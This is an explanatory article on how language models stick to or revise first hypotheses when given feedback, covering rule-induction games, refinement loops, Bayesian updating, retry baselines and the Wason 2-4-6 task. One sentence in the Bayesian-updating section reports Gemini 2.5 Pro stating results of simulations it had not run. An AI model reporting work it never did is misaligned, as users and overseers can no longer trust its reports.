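# How language models hold to their initial hypotheses, and when feedback makes them revise

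## What an initial hypothesis is, and how revision is tested

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Researchers often give a model a problem to solve by trial and error, such as finding the rule behind some examples or writing a program that passes a set of tests. The model usually proposes one candidate early on, and its hypothesis is the rule, program or answer that it currently presents as correct. When it then receives evidence, such as counterexamples, test results or criticism, it can keep the hypothesis, amend it or replace it. Experiments measure which of these it does and whether it chose well.

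In the pilot experiment *Numberwang*, eleven models each tried to discover ten hidden rules about lists of integers. A model saw three lists that fit the rule, then proposed five new lists per round and learned which of them fit. One rule was that the number of elements in the list must be prime. In a run dated 1 January 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers), started from lists of five, three and seven numbers. It guessed that the numbers in a list share common factors. It dropped the idea outright after two of its test lists, [4, 9, 25] and [23, 29, 31], fit the rule despite having no common factors.

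o1-preview next guessed that any list of positive integers fit the rule, and from then on it only adjusted that guess. Lists with a zero or a negative number fit and the empty list did not, so it changed the guess to any non-empty list of integers. Then two single-integer lists failed, and it changed the guess to at least two integers between −99 and 99. When it found that 100 and −100 were also allowed, it removed the limits and submitted "at least two integers, of any value" as its answer.

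That answer fits every list o1-preview had seen. It is wrong because a list of four integers breaks the true rule, and none of the model's twenty test lists had more than three elements. The failed single-element lists hinted that the rule might be about length, but o1-preview used them only to add a minimum length to its existing rule. *Numberwang* compares such repairs to epicycles, the extra circles ancient astronomers added to keep an Earth-centred model of the planets consistent with observation.

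o1-preview found three of the ten rules, and the average across models was 11%. Newer models do much better at games of this sort. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs play the game of science*, tested models for Hugging Face on a version of the card game Eleusis, where the player has to discover which cards a secret rule allows, and GPT 5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97% of rounds. Overgrown hypotheses still turn up there, though. In one round the true rule was that ranks come in pairs. The guess of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, included that condition and buried it under others about suits and about how often each rank may appear.

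### How a first attempt enters the next one

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text in view, including the instructions, the examples, and everything it has written so far. Its trained parameters do not change during an ordinary conversation, so a first attempt can influence a second only through that text.

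This lets us state exactly how two kinds of retry differ. Call the first hypothesis h1 and the feedback on it f. In refinement, the model sees both when it produces a new hypothesis h, so h comes from the distribution P(h | task, h1, f), the probability of h given the task, the first hypothesis and the feedback. In resampling, the model sees only the original prompt, so h comes from P(h | task). *SEQ@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation of feedback on this distinction, adding each failed attempt and its feedback to the history.

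Refinement adds the model's first hypothesis and feedback on it to the prompt, and these can have opposite effects. The feedback may rule out the hypothesis, while the text of the hypothesis makes similar text more probable. An experiment that only compares retrying with feedback to not retrying cannot separate the two effects. Earlier text also influences later text within a single answer, because a guess that a reasoning model writes down early becomes part of the context for the rest of its reasoning.

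Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a similar-looking effect in people, which they called anchoring, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They showed their subjects a spin of a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. The wheel carried no information about the question, so any difference between the groups was error. Anchoring is harder to identify when a model revises its own first attempt, because even a failed program may be mostly right. In the work on language models, anchoring therefore has to mean that an earlier number, answer or program has more influence than the information in it justifies, and a second attempt that resembles the first is not enough to establish that.

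### Why a wrong hypothesis survives

A model can keep its initial hypothesis for at least four reasons: a strong prior from training, the influence of text in its context, a poor choice of evidence, or a failure to use evidence it has received. Papers often group these under "anchoring" or "confirmation bias", but they need different remedies.

Training makes some hypotheses more probable than others before the model has seen any evidence. In the Eleusis game, "only face cards" and "only ace, 2 and 3" are equally complex as computer code, yet Louapre found that models discover the face-card rule more easily, presumably because face cards are a familiar category. This kind of prior is already part of P(h | task), so clearing the first attempt from the conversation does not remove it, and ten fresh attempts may all return the same wrong answer.

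The text of an earlier attempt can influence a model only while it is in the context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong solutions placed in the context push reasoning models towards errors with a similar structure, even when the prompt explicitly marks those solutions as wrong. So a model can be told that an attempt failed and still write something close to it. One can test for this effect by removing the attempt and checking whether the error disappears.

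A model that picks its own tests may never see the observation that would have corrected it. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted Peter Wason's 1960 number game and found that eleven models tended to propose positive tests, which are examples that should fit if the current guess is right. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), following earlier work in psychology, explains that whether this is a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the truth. A positive test can expose a guess that is too broad, but only an example outside the guess can expose one that is too narrow. o1-preview's final guess was too broad, and a positive test, a list of four integers, would have refuted it. "Confirmation bias" is thus the wrong name for what happened at the end of that run, where the model varied the sign and size of its numbers but hardly varied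 the length of its lists.

The remaining possibility is that the model receives the decisive evidence but keeps its answer. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives traced examples from agents, which are models that act in steps with software tools. One agent retrieved a list of twenty candidate molecules that included the correct one, but guessed without consulting the list. Another mistook a directory for a file while running a physics simulation, blamed the resulting failure on the heating rate, and revised none of its six hypotheses across three errors. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common the fault is.

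*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested whether Claude agents' answers depend on the evidence by giving them paired versions of the same data-analysis tasks. When the evidence behind the correct answer was missing from the data, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit, although they did notice it was missing. Reversing the evidence often did not change their answers either. Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. This makes it unlikely that the agents had considered the data and overruled them because of a strong prior, as a scientist might reasonably do when data contradict known biology.

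Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate what models predict from what they decide more cleanly in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, by measuring both in the same situations. They gave language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, a history of observations that increasingly disagreed with a simple rule. The models' predictions of the next label shifted as the failures accumulated, but their decision about whether to adopt a richer kind of rule did not change when they had only the history to go on.

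### When keeping the first guess is right

None of this counts as failure without a standard for how far a given piece of evidence ought to move a hypothesis. The usual standard is Bayes' rule. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring how far models bend their beliefs towards a user's, describes its parts: a prior belief, the likelihood of the evidence under each possible state of the world, and the posterior belief that results. For a hypothesis A and an observation e,

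P(A | e) = P(e | A) × P(A) / P(e).

Suppose that only two rules are possible, A with prior probability 0.9 and B with 0.1. An observation then favours B five to one, because it has probability 0.2 if A is true and 1 if B is true. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.18 for A and 0.10 for B, so the probability of A falls to 0.18/0.28, or about 0.64. A model that still presents A as its best guess is behaving correctly, provided that it has become less sure. If a second, independent observation of the same kind arrives, the probability of A falls to about 0.26, and keeping A as the best guess is a mistake. An experimenter therefore learns little from counting how often a model changes its answer without also knowing how strong the evidence was.

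In a game with exact rules and reliable feedback, an observation that hypothesis A forbids has likelihood zero under A, which rules A out whatever its prior. "A, with an exception" can still fit the observation, but it is a different hypothesis with its own prior. Recording an exception could be a reasonable revision or a way to avoid giving up A.

Li and colleagues built an environment in which the answer can be computed. Each of its sixteen input positions has a label of 0 or 1, which noise flips with probability 0.08. In one history, fourteen of sixteen observations fit the rule "every input from 4 upwards has label 1", and the two that don't are both at input 15. They could be noise, a quirk of input 15, or a sign that the true rule is an interval ending at 14. The exact probabilities are 0.71 for the interval type of rule and 0.21 for a local exception. The best action also depends on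 the penalty for switching to the richer type of rule and on how many remaining predictions would benefit. With the same evidence and input 16 coming next, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 16 moves the best action from switching, to waiting for one more label, to recording an exception at 15. A high penalty can therefore justify patching the old rule, but this defence is weak in a game like o1-preview's, where another test carries almost no penalty.

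How closely models follow Bayes' rule depends heavily on the model and on how much computation it is allowed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model it tested updated its beliefs less than the rule requires, and that larger models were more consistent with the rule. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes an automated research system, reports a model that updated too much. The model held a strong prior belief and then read 25 facts supporting it and 25 against it. Its stated probability dropped to 0.51, as though it had no prior, while an explicit Bayesian combination gave 0.74.

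More recent results are better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and put the prior and all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. With reasoning turned off, models' answers were far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. Recent models came close to the exact answer when reasoning was turned on, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. On a harder version with no closed-form solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had not run. When given a Python environment, it ran the simulations and matched the ideal reasoner.

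Current models can do the calculation when they are given the list of hypotheses and the likelihoods, but they aren't given these in rule induction (inferring a general rule from examples) or in programming. A model has to think of a rival rule before it can give it any weight, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to come up with one. In five rounds, o1-preview listed thirty possible rules, many of them near-duplicates, but never proposed that the number of elements had to be prime.

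### Why retries need a control

Suppose that a model fails a task, reads a test report, tries again up to four times, and ends with a higher success rate than it had after one attempt. It is tempting to credit the report. But a model's output is partly random, and five attempts are better than one even if it learns nothing in between. If each attempt succeeds independently with chance 0.2, all five fail with chance 0.8 to the fifth power, about 0.33, so at least one succeeds with chance 0.67. In general the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

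1 − (1 − p)^K,

where p is the chance for a single attempt. Averaged over a set of tasks, this quantity is called pass@K. A feedback loop that reaches 0.60 after five attempts has tripled the single-attempt rate and has still done worse than starting afresh each time.

A feedback loop should therefore be compared with an equal number of fresh attempts at the same tasks, using the same checker. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that a small code model given test feedback scored 12.2 percentage points higher than it did without retrying, but 6.1 points lower than it did with resampling. The fresh attempts have to be random draws, because a model that always picks its most probable token will return the same program every time.

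The figure of 0.67 assumes that every task is equally hard, which real tasks are not. Take a benchmark where half the tasks have a success chance of 0.4 and the other half are out of the model's reach. The average for a single attempt is again 0.2, but five attempts now solve only 46% of the tasks, because the extra draws on the impossible half are wasted. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the general case as

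pass@K = 1 − E[(1 − p)^K],

where E stands for the average over tasks. For more than one attempt, this is always lower than the simple formula applied to the average p, unless all tasks are equally difficult.

If a model can solve a task at all, the chance that K attempts all fail shrinks exponentially with K. Across a benchmark, the average failure rate can shrink much more slowly, as a power of K, because the remaining tasks have tiny success rates. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this slow decline appears exactly when the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero. For instance, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after K attempts is 1/(K + 1), or a tenth after nine attempts and a hundredth after ninety-nine.

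Success rates can fall across repeated attempts simply because the easy tasks are solved and drop out. In the half-impossible benchmark, fresh attempts succeed on 20% of tasks at the first try, 15% of the remaining tasks at the second, and about 11% of what remains at the third. This decline comes entirely from the easy tasks dropping out, since no fresh attempt can see an earlier idea to get stuck on. If a loop with feedback showed the same decline, it might be mistaken for a sign that the model was stuck on its first idea.

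Revision sometimes does better than the control, in which the model starts again. On a set of specialist reasoning tasks, Yen and colleagues found that no model they tried solved more than about 14% through independent attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% in five attempts when a critic model commented on each failure.

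## Inducing a rule from fixed examples

When an experimenter chooses all the examples in advance, a poor choice of tests can no longer explain why a wrong hypothesis survives. The model sees, say, eight lists of numbers, each paired with the list that a hidden function returns for it, and has to work out the function. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, set out a procedure for such tasks, which they call iterative hypothesis refinement. It runs as follows:

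1. The model reads the examples and proposes N rules.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program such as a Python interpreter or a grammar parser, applies every rule to every example. If the rules are in English, the model first translates them into Python.
3. Each rule h gets a score s(h), the share of the examples for which it gives the right output. The procedure keeps the rule with the highest score.
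4. If that rule gets every example right, the loop ends. Otherwise its errors go back to the model, each with the input, the expected output and the output that the rule gave. The model then proposes N new rules, and the loop runs for at most T rounds.

A final test on unseen examples shows whether the surviving rule is correct. Qiu and colleagues ran the procedure with GPT-4 on four sets of tasks. In ACRE, the model must work out which objects switch on a machine, and in MiniSCAN, the grammar of a tiny invented language. List Functions uses lists of numbers, and MiniARC uses five-by-five coloured grids. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the final rule got every unseen example right.

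| Rules per round (N) | Maximum rounds (T) | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 48.0 | 70.0 | 52.4 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 47.0 | 95.0 | 52.8 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 59.0 | 85.0 | 61.2 | 14.6 |

On List Functions, four more candidates added 10.0 points, while two more rounds added 10.4 with fewer proposals (at most three, instead of five). Extra rounds helped far more than extra candidates on the invented language, but less on the grids. Combining the two gave the best result on three of the four sets, but allowed up to fifteen proposals. Qiu and colleagues did not run fifteen proposals in a single round, so we can't tell from the last row how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

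On MiniSCAN, unlike the other tasks, adding candidates to the three-round loop lowered the result from 95% to 85%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the loop overfitted. It selects rules by their score on examples the model has already seen, so with more candidates it can pick one that fits those examples but generalises badly.

### A patch and a new rule

Four of the examples from one list-function task show how this can happen:

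- [97, 97, 97, 97] → [97, 97, 97]
- [4, 4, 4] → [4, 4]
- [33, 0, 4, 1, 2, 24, 66] → []
- [76, 42, 17, 76, 17] → [76, 17]

Suppose a model's first rule is "drop the first number". This rule gives the correct output for the first two lists. It wrongly returns [0, 4, 1, 2, 24, 66] for the third and [42, 17, 76, 17] for the fourth, so it scores 2 out of 4, and the model is shown both errors.

In the second round, the model might patch the rule so that it still drops the first number, but returns an empty list if no number repeats and the last two numbers if some repeat and others don't. Or it might propose a new rule that keeps a number only if the same number appeared earlier in the list. Both rules score 4 out of 4, so either would end the loop. But for [5, 5, 8], the patched rule returns [5, 8] and the new rule returns [5].

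Both rules predict every example perfectly, so they get the same score. Only a prior preference for simpler rules can separate them, and it counts against the patched rule, which needed a separate exception for each example it got wrong. Even that preference doesn't settle every choice here. GPT-4's actual rule for this task was to remove the last occurrence of each number, plus a redundant clause about numbers that appear more than twice. That rule also fits all four examples, but it gives a different output from the "already appeared" rule on [5, 7, 7, 5].

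Qiu and colleagues saw GPT-4 patch its rules in this way. In one task it proposed "Remove the value 2 from the input list" and, after feedback, changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contains a 6 and otherwise remove 2. They write that it tended to add exceptions for specific examples and seldom tried an entirely new hypothesis, so it failed when its first idea was entirely wrong. They base this on reading cases and don't report how many fit the pattern.

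The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) distinguishes holding an old hypothesis with less confidence from forming a new one. Someone who believes that all swans are white and then sees a black one can retreat to "almost all swans are white", which keeps the old hypothesis. "Swans' colour depends on their habitat" is a new hypothesis, because it offers an explanation that the old one lacked. GPT-4's rule about 6 and 2 changes the predictions without explaining anything more, so it fits neither category.

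### Which errors refinement repairs

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) applied feedback at a different point. GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses in English for each task and condensed them into eight. It then wrote eight Python programs for each of the eight, and revised the programs for up to three rounds if none fitted the examples. The English hypotheses stayed fixed throughout. On a sample of 100 tasks from ARC, a collection of grid puzzles, GPT-4 solved 17% when it predicted the output grid directly and 30% with the full procedure.

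The procedure solved 24% of the tasks without revision and 28%, 28% and 30% after one, two and three rounds of feedback. When people wrote the hypotheses, it solved 38% before feedback and 44%, 45% and 45% after each round. Revision added about as much when the English hypotheses were good, which suggests that it mostly corrected the code. The lack of correct hypotheses limited the results more, since GPT-4's 64 hypotheses included a correct one for only 49 of the 100 tasks.

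In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the same procedure with GPT-4o on 100 list functions, adding one example at a time, and used another model call to judge whether each English hypothesis matched the true rule. In 46.4% of trials, at least one of the 64 hypotheses was correct, but the condensing step discarded all the correct ones in about a quarter of those trials. When a correct hypothesis survived both steps, the resulting program got the held-out example right 95.9% of the time, compared with 37.0% when none of the original hypotheses was correct.

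Refinement produced a program that fitted all the training examples in only 4.3% of the cases with a semantically wrong hypothesis, and even a program that fitted them may not have captured the true rule. Parab and colleagues conclude that refinement mainly fixes syntax and runtime errors. Trials that never produced a program fitting all the training examples used 136 program versions on average, compared with about 50 for trials that did.

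The wording of their prompt may have contributed to this. The model receives the English hypothesis as a hint, along with the failed program, and is told to write a fix based on both. No part of the prompt suggests dropping the hint. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), on a harder successor to ARC, starts from the same diagnosis that when a program fails its examples, the fault may lie in the induced rule rather than the code. If the feedback contains only the failed outputs, the model has to work out which of the two is wrong.

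The more recent *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) shows that refinement can recover from a poor first hypothesis. Its system looks for logical formulas that fit a set of examples. A verifier measures the error of each formula, symbolic search edits it, and the best formula so far becomes the starting point for the next model call. The paper compares this method with repeated generation by the same model on the same tasks, a control that Qiu and colleagues lacked. On one benchmark, the median error of the first formula was 6.1% on tasks where both methods found an exact solution and 32.1% on tasks where only *Hypothesis Frontier* did. The additional solutions thus came from tasks where the first formula was far from correct. Symbolic search contributed to these results, so they are evidence about a combined system more than about a model revising its own hypothesis.

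### First guesses and revisions by people and models

In *IDEA*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared how language models and people revise their hypotheses. They wrote 300 puzzles of three types, in which the solver gathers evidence by acting. In the first type, the solver enters numbers into hidden functions to find their coefficients. In the second, the code to a locked door depends on the paintings in a gallery. In the third, the solver must produce a target string using a reactor that combines strings of letters by an unknown rule.

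In their method, also called IDEA, the model states an initial hypothesis, plans how to test or use it, acts, and then decides whether to revise the hypothesis or act again. The baseline model reasons before each action but never writes down a hypothesis. He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama3-70B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B, allowing at most fifteen actions per puzzle. The method raised GPT-4o's success rate from 43.3% to 50.3% and Llama3-70B's from 19.7% to 29.0%, but did little for the weakest models. Fifty people, who attempted three puzzles each, solved 63.3% of them.

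Three computer-science graduate students, all co-authors of the paper, then read the hypotheses from a random half of the puzzles and judged whether the first hypothesis was correct and whether each revision was better than the previous version. GPT-4o's first hypothesis was right about 30% of the time and people's about 10%. But 40% of people's revisions were improvements, compared with less than 20% of the models'. People also needed only about four actions for each revision that helped. The models often failed to detect that an observation contradicted their hypothesis, and on the reactor puzzles Llama3-70B rarely revised at all.

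These figures probably exaggerate how much worse the models were at revising. If a model gets 30% of the rules right immediately, those are likely to be the easy ones, so the rules it has to revise are harder than the ones people revise. People also tended not to commit themselves while unsure, and a vague first hypothesis is easy to improve. The pattern over time is harder to explain in these ways, though. Of the puzzles the models solved, they solved 89% within the first ten actions, while people started slowly and kept solving puzzles as evidence came in.

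All five of those models are now old. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, tried both IDEA and Qiu and colleagues' refinement loop on two smaller models of 2026, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. Their tasks are text adventures with a fixed set of demonstrations. In half of the tasks a hidden rule determines which weapon defeats a guardian, given the guardian's class and role, and in the other half it determines which extra steps the hero must take and when. The demonstrations always contain enough information to recover the rule. The score is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency term,

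(n/t − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of tries that brute force would need and t is the number that the model took. A success on the first try counts 1, and a success on the last possible try counts 0.

Averaged over both models and all tasks, IDEA raised this score by 0.097 and the refinement loop raised it by 0.059. Most of the gains came from the weapon tasks, and they were largest where the model had the most room to improve. For example, on the rule that class determines a weapon's size and role determines its colour, refinement raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.42 to 0.87 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.93 to 0.97. Neither method reliably helped with rules about steps. With the refinement loop, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly lower on all four of those tasks, although none of the drops was statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens, so these results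 are weak evidence of what a model could do with a long chain of reasoning.

### Stating a rule and applying it

To notice that a rule gives a wrong answer and revise it, a model must be able to apply the rule. Qiu and colleagues tested this by removing the interpreter that executed GPT-4's rules and asking GPT-4 to apply them to new examples itself. Accuracy fell on every set of tasks. On MiniSCAN, where applying the grammar takes several nested steps, GPT-4 solved over 80% of tasks when a parser executed its rules and almost none when it applied them itself.

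In a variant of the loop without outside help, GPT-4 checked its own rules and wrote its own feedback. It solved 52.0% of the list functions, compared with 61.2% with the interpreter, and none of the MiniSCAN tasks. A model that misapplies its rules when checking them against the examples may keep a wrong rule or abandon a correct one.

He and colleagues found a similar gap when they told the models the true rule at the start. GPT-4o then solved 91% of the door puzzles but only 30% of the reactor puzzles, where it had to plan a sequence of reactions. People solved 68% of the reactor puzzles without being told the rule. Some apparent failures to learn a rule in such games therefore come from difficulty using it.

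A model can also score better for its play than for its description of the rule. Zheng and colleagues asked six models to put the hidden rule into words, and one of the six, Qwen3.5-27B, graded all the descriptions. In a task where one role overrides the usual rule, Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 0.60 for its play and zero for its description. They attribute part of this pattern to copying: when few weapons are possible, a model can do fairly well by choosing one it has seen in the demonstrations. On one of the weapon tasks, the scores of the two models they examined followed the success rate expected from copying more closely than they followed the amount of information about the rule. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a model holds the right hypothesis, or any hypothesis.

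### When some of the examples are wrong

In the tasks so far, every counterexample was reliable, so a rule that failed one had to change. If examples can contain errors, a mismatch may not be a reason to revise the rule. When Qiu and colleagues corrupted one of eight examples in the list tasks, GPT-4 did substantially worse. Warning it that some examples might be wrong recovered only part of the loss. People also did worse, but their relative drop was smaller.

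Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this more thoroughly in *Patterns Over Principles*, using list functions, simple ciphers and addition in bases 7, 8 and 9. Each model saw ten examples, up to three of them wrong, and was told that there might be noise. In the addition tasks, the wrong examples were ordinary base-10 sums, so they fit the most familiar rule.

Their refinement algorithm differs from Qiu and colleagues' loop mainly in how it starts. The model proposes one rule from all the examples and several more from random subsets of them. A Python interpreter runs every rule on the full set, and the most accurate one becomes the current rule. The model then receives a sample of the cases that this rule gets right and wrong, and writes a revision. The revision replaces the current rule only if it is more accurate. The loop stops when accuracy reaches a set threshold or when it reaches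 the limit on rounds.

The subsets help because some of them contain no errors, so a rule proposed from one of those isn't affected by the bad example. If one of ten examples is wrong and each subset holds five, half of all possible subsets are error-free, and five random subsets include at least one error-free subset about 97% of the time.

When one in ten examples was wrong, GPT-4o solved 40.4% of the list functions by reasoning step by step and answering once. Picking the best of several initial rules raised this to 54.0%, and refinement raised it to 57.2%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 52.0% to 62.8% and then 64.8%. Most of the improvement came from starting with several independent rules and choosing reliably between them. The main exception was GPT-4o on base-8 addition, where refinement raised the result from 40% to 51%.

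Li and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of tasks on which a model has the same outcome with clean and with noisy examples. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 65 of 100 tasks in each condition with the Atbash cipher, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. With noisy examples, it failed fifteen tasks it had solved with clean ones and solved fifteen it had failed, giving a consistency score of 70%. Some of these changes would probably also appear between two runs on identical examples, so the score reflects ordinary randomness as well as the effect of noise.

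The errors show the influence of training. GPT-4o mistook base-7 and base-9 sums for base-8 sums, or for decimal sums with a constant added. It also mistook the Atbash cipher for a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places. DeepSeek-R1 made the same cipher error in the tasks it failed. The two ciphers are about equally complex, but the Caesar cipher is much better known. GPT-4o solved 68% of the Caesar tasks with clean examples and 48% of the Atbash tasks.

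### What a counterexample adds

Even ten correct examples can fit many different programs. In *CodeARC*, a benchmark by Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), a model has to reconstruct a hidden Python function from its behaviour. The model starts with ten input-output pairs and can query the function on inputs it chooses, up to a total of thirty pairs. When it submits a program, testing software searches for an input on which the program and the hidden function give different outputs. If the software finds one, the model sees that input with both outputs and may submit one more program.

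The benchmark has 1,114 functions in two versions, one with their original names and one with every name replaced by "solution". OpenAI's o3-mini was the best of the eighteen models, solving 59.5% of the functions with their original names and 52.7% with the names replaced. The other reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek came next.

Across both versions, 67.6% of the first programs that o3-mini wrote agreed with all ten initial examples, but only 38.9% passed the search for disagreements. So in 28.7% of cases, the model's hypothesis was wrong even though it fit all ten.

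After the second submission, the success rate over both versions was 56.1%. A counterexample and another try added about 17 percentage points and corrected about 28% of the programs that had failed. Letting o3-mini choose up to twenty inputs raised its final success rate from 51.3% to 56.1%. The two gains come from different comparisons, but they suggest that one input chosen to expose an error helps more than many that the model picks itself.

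Wei and colleagues also varied the number of submissions, and all four models they tested succeeded more often with each additional one. They attribute this improvement to the counterexamples. However, each extra submission is also another attempt, and no model in this comparison made a second attempt without seeing the counterexample. The 17 points are therefore an upper limit on what the counterexample itself contributed.

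In an interaction that Wei and colleagues describe in detail, the hidden function checks whether all the elements of a list are different. The model's first program compared the elements in pairs. The counterexample was a list whose elements Python cannot put into a set. The hidden function raised an error on this list, but the model's program did not. The model inferred that the function must use a set and rewrote all of its code to match. Counting changed lines would have wrongly suggested a change of hypothesis, because the model had been right about the function's purpose from the start.

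Later work has improved on these results by changing how the system handles its hypotheses. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) keeps a probability distribution over candidate programs and uses it to select the next query. For most of the models tested on CodeARC, this method beat an agent that relied on the language model alone, by up to 22 percentage points.

### Revision that makes a definition longer

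Philosophers use a similar loop when they define a concept, look for a counterexample and repair the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do this for twenty concepts, including "friend", "game" and "to lie". One model instance invents a case that the current definition gets wrong, another revises the definition, and the process repeats. No interpreter can check the results, so Claude Opus 4.5 rated the definitions and counterexamples, and five people with philosophical training judged a sample of 60 counterexamples.

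Early counterexamples were often good. One model countered the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" with a stressed professional poker player who does not enjoy playing, and all the judges accepted the case. In chains of fifty rounds that alternated between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rated accuracy of the definitions rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, but their average length kept growing, from 11 words to 95. The models were prompted not to merely list exceptions, but the longer definitions increasingly consisted of special cases.

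Much of this revision was in response to invalid counterexamples. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted as valid fell from 48% at the start of the chains to 9% at the end. Opus was also more lenient than the human judges, accepting 60% of the sample of 60, while they accepted 32% on average. Once a definition was reasonably good, the right response to most counterexamples was to leave it unchanged, but the procedure required a revision every round.

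Drucker and Mahowald also found similar results whether each model saw all the earlier counterexamples and repairs or only the current definition. Seeing the full history did not stop the models from going back and forth. In chains run entirely with Opus, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, appeared and disappeared about four times in ten rounds. Because the models saw the current definition in every chain, the comparison cannot show whether a model that wrote a new definition from scratch would have done better.

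## The 2-4-6 game: choosing tests for a guessed rule

Since 1960, psychologists have used a game about three numbers to study how people choose tests for a guess. Experiments that let language models choose their own tests use the game's design, and the dispute over what the game measures applies to them too.

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. The students had to discover the rule, "three numbers in increasing order", by writing down more triples, with a reason for each. After every triple, Wason said whether it fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, they could continue until the 45-minute limit.

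Many students first guessed a narrower rule, such as "numbers that increase by two", and tested it with triples like 8, 10, 12. That triple fits both the guess and the true rule, so Wason answered yes. Every other triple that increases by two gets the same answer, so a student who tries only such triples will never find the mistake. A "no" doesn't necessarily help either. The triple 6, 4, 2 breaks both the guess and the true rule, so a student who believes the guess would expect a "no". Only a triple that breaks the guess but fits the true rule, such as 2, 4, 7, can refute the guess.

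Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one announced nothing. Wason checked each triple against the reasons the student had given so far and computed the ratio of incompatible to compatible triples. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. The six also tried more triples before announcing a rule, an average of 8.0 against 3.7 for the 22. First ideas tended to last, since 18 of the 22 wrong announcements contained the idea behind the student's first triple.

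Some students held on to a rule even after Wason had rejected it. In more than half of the cases, the next triple they tried still fit the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing that it was new. But ten of the 22 found the correct rule at their second announcement, and 21 of the 29 had found it by the end. Many of them found it only after Wason told them that their rule was wrong, which their own tests had not shown.

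### When positive tests are sensible

Wason concluded that few intelligent adults spontaneously try to refute their own beliefs. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that positive tests did badly because of how Wason had built the game. H is the set of triples that fit the guess, and R is the set that fit the true rule. The table shows the five possible relations between H and R when the guess is "increasing by two".

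| Relation | Example of a true rule | Positive test that refutes the guess | Negative test that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| H lies inside R (guess too narrow) | increasing numbers | none exists | 2, 4, 7 |
| R lies inside H (guess too broad) | consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 | none exists |
| H and R partly overlap | three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |
| H and R share nothing | decreasing numbers | 6, 8, 10 | 9, 5, 1 |
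| H equals R | increasing by two | none exists | none exists |

A player normally doesn't know which relation holds. One who could list the candidate rules and weight them could pick the test with the highest expected information gain, the one whose answer would reduce uncertainty most on average, but Wason's students mostly had one guess at a time. Klayman and Ha point out that "seek disconfirmation" can mean testing a case you expect to break the guessed rule or testing the case most likely to prove you wrong. In Wason's game these are the same, but if the guess is too broad, testing cases you expect to break it can never refute it.

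They also worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a guess in general. Let h be the share of all cases that the guess covers and t the share that the true rule covers. Let z₊ be the chance that a random positive test refutes the guess and z₋ the chance that a random negative test does. Every case that fits the true rule lies either inside the guess or outside it, so

t = h(1 − z₊) + (1 − h)z₋.

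If the guess is about the right size, h is close to t, and the equation reduces to

z₊ ≈ z₋ × (1 − t)/t.

Positive tests are therefore the better choice whenever the rule covers less than half of all cases. Suppose there are 600 cases, the guess and the rule cover 100 each, and they share 60. A positive test has a 40% chance of refuting the guess, since 40 of the 100 cases inside the guess would refute it, while a negative test has only an 8% chance, since 40 of the 500 cases outside would. Klayman and Ha argue that most hypotheses people care about concern such minorities, for example people with a certain disease.

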